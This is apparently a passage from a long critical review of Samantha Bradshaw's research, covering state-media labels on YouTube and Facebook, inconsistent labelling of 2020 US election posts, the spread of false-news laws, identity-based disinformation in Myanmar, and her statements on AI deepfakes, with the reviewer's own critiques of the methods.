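| Voice of America | United States | 962 | 34.2% | 34.7% | No |

The label clearly had the expected effect of making viewers more critical only at TRT World, where the odds of a critical comment roughly doubled. At RT, the odds fell by 22%, based on the reported odds ratio of 0.78, though Bradshaw and colleagues describe the fall as about 30%. Their regression implies that criticism of RT as a source, rather than of what it reported, fell further, from about 9% of comments to about 3%.

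Likes per thousand views declined on all five channels, but the researchers judged only RT's decline, from 18.4 to 7.1, to be statistically significant. They reported a p-value of 0.006, but their test statistic of −1.99 gives a p-value of at least about 0.047 in a standard two-sided test, which makes even RT's result borderline.

Bradshaw and colleagues suggested that RT received fewer likes and also less criticism because it has two audiences. In their account, casual viewers saw the notice and held back their likes, while committed viewers, who write more of the comments, defended the channel because they felt that the notice challenged their views. TRT World was newer and less widely known as a government outlet, so viewers learned something new from its label. This explanation is reasonable, but the researchers had no information about who the commenters were or what they believed beforehand.

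Criticism did not significantly increase at Al Jazeera or Voice of America, so the figures show no sign that the labels damaged trust in either channel by lumping independent broadcasters together with propaganda outlets, as critics had feared. Bradshaw and colleagues linked the pattern at both channels to how political the videos were, rather than to the label. That doesn't fit their tables, because the drop in criticism at Al Jazeera remained significant after they controlled for political content, and Voice of America had no drop.

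The larger difficulty is that there was no comparison group of similar channels without labels, so anything else that changed that week, including the news, could have produced the differences. Trump gave the State of the Union address on 30 January, in the "before" period. On 3 February, the first day of the "after" period, rebels in Syria shot down a Russian jet and its pilot died, which could easily have brought sympathetic comments to RT. With only about 18 videos per channel, one such story can change the result.

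Only viewers in the United States saw the notice, and YouTube comments don't reveal where their writers live, so it is also unclear which commenters saw it. Because the researchers collected comments until the end of February, some comments under the "before" videos may have come from people who had already seen a label. The comparison is useful evidence that labels did not uniformly increase scepticism, but it can't show that the label made RT's audience more loyal.

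Facebook began labelling state-controlled media in June 2020, and research found a stronger effect there than on YouTube. *Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling* combines several studies, in which labels reduced engagement with Russian and Chinese pages but might increase it for a country that users liked, such as Canada. The labels worked only if users noticed them. After Facebook introduced them, sharing of labelled posts fell by 34% and likes by 46%, according to Engadget's *Facebook’s ‘state-controlled media’ labels appear to reduce engagement*. As on YouTube, the response depended on what people already thought of the source.

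### Which election posts got a label

Labels can also fail because a platform applies them unevenly. Outsiders usually can't check this, since they don't know whether a moderator approved an unlabelled post or never saw it. In 2020 the Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a University of Washington centre, Graphika and an Atlantic Council lab, looked for misleading claims about the US election and reported some of them to the platforms. The platforms confirmed receiving the reports, so researchers could tell which posts the platforms had been alerted to. Bradshaw and Grossman (2022) wrote in *Were Facebook and Twitter Consistent in Labeling Misleading Posts* that they both "were a part of" the coalition.

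Bradshaw, Grossman and McCain used its records to assemble the data for *An investigation of social media labeling decisions preceding the 2020 U.S. election* (2023). The data included 603 tweets and 432 Facebook posts making 78 misleading claims. The researchers kept only claims with at least five posts still online on one platform. A computer script took a screenshot of each post and looked for a label, and at least one of the three researchers checked each result. The script was wrong 3.5% of the time.

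For 69% of the claims, Facebook treated every post making the claim the same way, and Twitter did so for 70%. These figures measure consistency rather than accuracy, because a platform that never labelled a false claim counted as consistent on it. A single exception was enough for a platform to count as inconsistent on a claim, as when Facebook labelled 54 of 55 posts alleging that Wisconsin had more votes than registered voters, and when Twitter labelled one of 136 tweets about a postal worker's story of backdated ballots.

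The researchers found a plausible pattern in seven of the 25 inconsistent cases. Twitter tended to label tweets that used the word "SharpieGate", but not tweets that used different words to claim that Sharpie pens spoiled ballots. It was also 22% more likely to label tweets from verified users, whose identity it had confirmed. That may have been sensible, since *The Long Fuse*, the Election Integrity Partnership's final report, identified verified accounts as the main repeat spreaders of false stories. The other 18 cases looked arbitrary. When Trump's supporters copied one of his tweets word for word, Twitter labelled some copies but not others posted within minutes of them.

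Bradshaw and Grossman guessed that different moderators had judged the posts separately. They recommended more training and simple automation that would let a platform decide once whether a news article needs a label and then apply that decision to every post that links to it.

The sample came from a coalition that two of the researchers had belonged to, and its analysts had chosen which posts to report. The researchers did not judge whether each post deserved a label, so their result depends less on the coalition's judgement. A more serious problem is that they had to leave out posts that had disappeared, because they often couldn't tell whether the user or the platform had removed them. If a platform deleted some copies of a claim and left the others unlabelled, Bradshaw and colleagues would have counted its treatment of that claim as consistent.

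## American University: laws on false news, security and AI

In autumn 2022 Bradshaw joined American University's School of International Service as an assistant professor in new technology and security, in the Department of Foreign Policy and Global Security. The university's faculty page lists her at the same rank, with two courses for autumn 2025. One was on AI, security and the politics of technology, and the other was a practicum on online trust and safety, the industry's term for keeping abuse off platforms.

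Bradshaw had mostly studied how governments use disinformation while she was at Oxford and Stanford, and at American University she also began to study the actions they justified as efforts to stop it.

### The center and other appointments

Bradshaw directs the university's Center for Security, Innovation, and New Technology, where researchers study the security problems and power struggles that come with digital technology. She began there as an associated faculty member, the title given in a Global Taiwan Institute biography. In autumn 2024 she took over the center with William Akoto and Trey Herr. American University's *Center for Security, Innovation, and New Technology Welcomes New Co-Directors* calls all three co-directors, while its *Meet Our Team* lists Bradshaw as director, Akoto as director of research and Herr as managing director. Bradshaw was already using the title of director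 that autumn, and a recent Tech Policy Press biography also uses it.

The three chose four research areas for the center: state-sponsored cyber operations; technology, security and the geopolitics of firms; a "Democracy Innovation Lab"; and frontier technologies such as AI and quantum computing. The center and the Balsillie School in Waterloo also run a policy-writing contest for students.

Outside the university, Bradshaw was a Lightning Scholar in 2024–25 at Perry World House, the University of Pennsylvania's institute for global affairs. Before that she was a fellow at the International Strategy Forum, a Schmidt Futures programme, according to the University of Pennsylvania. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a scientific body, has published a profile of her.

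### Counting laws against false news

In *Chilling Legislation*, Lim and Bradshaw (2023) counted 105 laws against false or misleading information that 78 countries passed between 2011 and 2022. Gabrielle Lim was a doctoral fellow at the Citizen Lab in Toronto. Monzima Haque, a doctoral candidate at American University, joined them for a longer academic study, *The Global Spread of Misinformation Laws* (Bradshaw, Lim and Haque, 2025), which covers laws from 2010 onward and found them in 80 countries.

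The researchers started with three existing collections of laws and policies. They then searched two news databases and Google for each of 177 countries and territories, combining its name with phrases such as "fake news" and words such as "law" or "bill". They counted new laws and amendments but not older laws that governments had used against false news. The count therefore omits Iran, which jails journalists for misinformation under long-standing defamation laws.

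The researchers used English search terms, so they may have missed laws that only the local press reported. Their count of laws is still more reliable than Oxford's count of cyber troops, because laws are public, unlike most troll teams.

Countries passed 14 of the 105 laws from 2011 to 2015 and 91 from 2016 to 2022. They passed 19 in 2018 and 36 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic, but only eight in 2021 and four in 2022.

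The 2025 study sorted the laws' provisions into four types and compared them across political systems, including electoral autocracies, which hold multiparty elections that are not free and fair.

| Type of provision | Liberal democracies | Electoral democracies | Electoral autocracies | Closed autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jail | 5 | 16 | 29 | 16 |
| Fines | 2 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Removal or correction of content | 1 | 3 | 18 | 10 |
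| Administrative duties | 2 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| All provisions | 10 | 38 | 90 | 48 |

Autocracies account for 138 of the 186 provisions. Content controls make up about a fifth of their provisions, compared with a twelfth in democracies. Penalties in autocracies often target individuals and journalists, while those in liberal democracies mostly target social media executives or people who knowingly help a foreign government interfere in politics. In Denmark, that kind of help can bring up to 12 years in prison. The table records what the laws allow, regardless of how often countries enforce them.

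### Effects on the press

Lim and Bradshaw were mainly concerned with independent journalism. They cite the Committee to Protect Journalists, a press freedom group, which recorded 22 journalists in prison on false news charges between 2011 and 2015 and 225 between 2016 and 2022. These totals seem to be sums of annual counts, so a journalist who spent three years in prison may be counted three times. Governments were jailing more journalists for "false news", but they can also bring such charges under older laws, so the figures don't show how much of the increase the new laws caused.

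A government can also pressure the press without jailing anyone. Under Singapore's 2019 law, any minister can declare a statement false and order a correction before a court considers whether the statement was true. The government used the law to make an opposition politician attach an official rebuttal to comments about the country's sovereign wealth funds. The government says the law doesn't cover opinion or satire, but this may not reassure satirists, because in 2019 a government media literacy council mistakenly presented satire as an example of fake news.

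The strongest argument for such laws is that some false claims, for instance about vaccines, do serious harm. Lim and Bradshaw accept that emergencies may justify restrictions, and they support laws that promote media literacy or make platforms more transparent. They object to vague bans with criminal penalties. They recommend better records of how governments use these laws, legal help for journalists and stronger self-regulation by the press. They acknowledge that self-censorship, perhaps the most widespread effect, is hard to measure.

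False-news laws are rarely repealed. Bolivia and Malaysia are the only two cases of repeal in the 2025 study, and appeals to human rights were not enough to bring it about in either country. Malaysia's opposition presented the 2018 Anti-Fake News Act as a way to hide government corruption, won that year's election and then repealed the law.

### Why the laws spread

False information is much older than these laws, so Bradshaw and colleagues looked for other reasons why the number of laws had suddenly increased. They used *securitization theory*, which holds that leaders can turn an ordinary problem into a security threat by persuading the public to see it as one. The threat then justifies measures that people would not normally accept.

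The researchers reviewed 57 English-language texts on misinformation laws and recorded which explanations each supported. They settled on four, and some texts supported more than one:

- **Harm on platforms (26 texts).** Scandals about foreign interference and false health claims made the public receptive to regulation.
- **Control of information (25 texts).** Governments that already wanted to restrict speech gained a respectable reason.
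- **The phrase "fake news" (15 texts).** Politicians used it to discredit critics. Malaysia's prime minister Najib Razak, for example, applied it to accusations of corruption.
- **Western influence (9 texts).** Governments elsewhere cited Western fears and laws. Singapore pointed to Russian interference in the 2016 US election.

Kyrgyzstan's government justified a law on "manipulating information" by citing French and German laws and the British white paper on online harms. The white paper had drawn on research by Bradshaw's former team at Oxford. The case supports the argument that alarm in democracies gave other governments a pretext for such laws.

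The review is a weak test of what caused the laws. It counts how often scholars gave each explanation, which may partly reflect what scholars like to write about. Bradshaw and colleagues also didn't compare the 80 countries with the 97 or so that passed no such law. People in those countries had also heard of "fake news" and the platform scandals, so these can't explain why one government legislated and another did not. The wish to control information might explain which governments acted, but it is too old to explain when they did. The review treats the pandemic as one example among others, but it probably deserves more weight, since more than a third of the laws in the earlier count date from 2020. The researchers posted their laws and coding in *Global Spread of Misinformation Laws (Dataset of Laws & Meta Analysis)*, so others can attempt the comparison with countries that passed no law.

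### Identity-based disinformation

Bradshaw was speaking about "identity-based propaganda" at Stanford by January 2022 (CDDRL, *Identity-based Propaganda*, 2022). She developed the idea with the Stanley Center for Peace and Security, an American policy organisation that held a workshop on it in June 2024. *Disinformation and Identity-Based Violence* (Bradshaw, 2024) describes *identity-based disinformation* as disinformation that uses racism, sexism or xenophobia for political gain. Unlike harassment, which usually singles out one person, it is meant to damage a whole group, though individuals suffer the consequences.

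Her main case is Myanmar. From 2012, military personnel posed as pop stars and national heroes on Facebook and spread hatred of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority. Facebook had 1.2 million active users in the country and one Burmese-speaking moderator, who worked in Ireland. It did not remove the military's accounts until late 2018, after violence had driven out more than 700,000 Rohingya. It then added 99 moderators who knew the country's languages, but in March 2022 the campaign group Global Witness found that Facebook had still approved advertisements containing hate speech against the Rohingya.

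Bradshaw argues that fact-checks do little against this material, because correcting one rumour about an ethnic group leaves the underlying prejudice in place. She recommends that platforms assess their effects on human rights in every country where they operate, hire moderators with local knowledge and work with local organisations. Facebook assessed its effects in Myanmar only after the harm had occurred, so the value of early assessments is still mostly unproven.

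The evidence for the harms is uneven. Bradshaw cites her tweet study with Henle as showing that foreign accounts weakened feminists' collective identity and ability to organise, but the study could not test this. The term "disinformation" is also loose. Bradshaw told a Canadian parliamentary committee in autumn 2024 that many of the more effective campaigns don't rely on false information. If so, some of what she calls disinformation falls outside the usual definition. This matters for the research on laws because a government with a vague ban on "disinformation" would welcome a broader meaning.

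### Infrastructure and online games

In a 2024 article in the Journal of Cyber Policy, Bradshaw and co-authors returned to the internet's infrastructure, which she had studied at CIGI. They argued that deception aimed at this infrastructure is less visible than false content but has more serious consequences, according to American University's *Samantha Bradshaw, Technical infrastructure as a hidden terrain of disinformation* (2024).

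The other project concerns video games. Bradshaw and Dean Jackson, a non-resident fellow at her center, wrote *Trust, Play, and Platforms* (2026) for the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. *Trust, Play, and Platforms* compares safety work in online games with safety work on social media. Both industries must moderate content, design for better behaviour and deal with abuse that moves between platforms. Game companies have more experience of letting communities moderate themselves, and Bradshaw and Jackson think policymakers could learn from it. They drew on experts' reflections at a September 2025 symposium, which can suggest measures to try without showing whether those measures reduce abuse.

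### Statements on generative AI

*Generative AI* produces text, images, audio or video on request. A *deepfake* is a realistic AI-made imitation of a person or event. Bradshaw's Oxford Internet Institute profile lists a Financial Times article of 11 January 2024, whose summary says experts feared that a viral deepfake could have a catastrophic effect on an election that year. The article, which Today in the Markets reposted as *The rising threat to democracy of AI-powered disinformation*, neither names nor quotes Bradshaw. The journalists cited Oxford's count of more than 80 countries, but their warnings came from other people.

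At the Canadian hearing, recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #134 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, an MP asked Bradshaw whether deepfakes were now so easy to make and spread that governments could only manage the problem. She agreed, but added that a deepfake is one step in a longer "kill chain". The people behind an operation must also create fake accounts and get them past a platform's checks, so many countermeasures use older methods that have little to do with AI, such as examining IP addresses. Bradshaw also said that researchers did not yet have a good understanding of whether state campaigns change how people vote, particularly in Canada, and that they needed better data from platforms to find out. She suggested that votes are hard to change because political views are closely tied to identity. She considered the harm to activists and female journalists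 better documented.

In the Stanley Center paper that November, Bradshaw wrote that generative AI was increasingly helping disinformation campaigns, particularly against female politicians and journalists, but she gave no figures. This appears to be her latest dated statement on the subject.

The 2024 elections mostly supported her caution. Simon and Altay concluded in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025) that the large effects predicted did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. In the US election, misleading edits made without AI appeared seven times as often as AI-generated content, according to a News Literacy Project count cited in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*.

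A campaign can also aim to change what people talk about rather than how they vote. Researchers at Clemson University measured how well a Russian campaign known as Storm-1516 did this by following 11 of its false stories about President Zelenskyy of Ukraine, including one that his wife had bought a million dollars' worth of Cartier jewellery. Almost nobody had mentioned Cartier and Zelenskyy together before, so the researchers could track that story by counting posts on X that contained both words. They told Jackson and Hendrix (2026), in *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*, that a story made up about 8% of all talk about Zelenskyy on average in the week after it appeared. The figure measures attention, so posts from people who mocked a story count as much as posts from people who believed it.

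The campaign also exposes a gap in the "kill chain" argument, because it spread its stories mainly through influencers, and checks for fake accounts won't stop real people from spreading them. Bradshaw had told the same committee about Russian payments to influencers in Africa's Sahel region. Her later research in Côte d'Ivoire and Mali, the subject of a talk announced in the Shorenstein Center's *Disinformation Without Deception*, suggests that Russian messages can work even on people who recognise them as misleading, if they fit an existing grievance.
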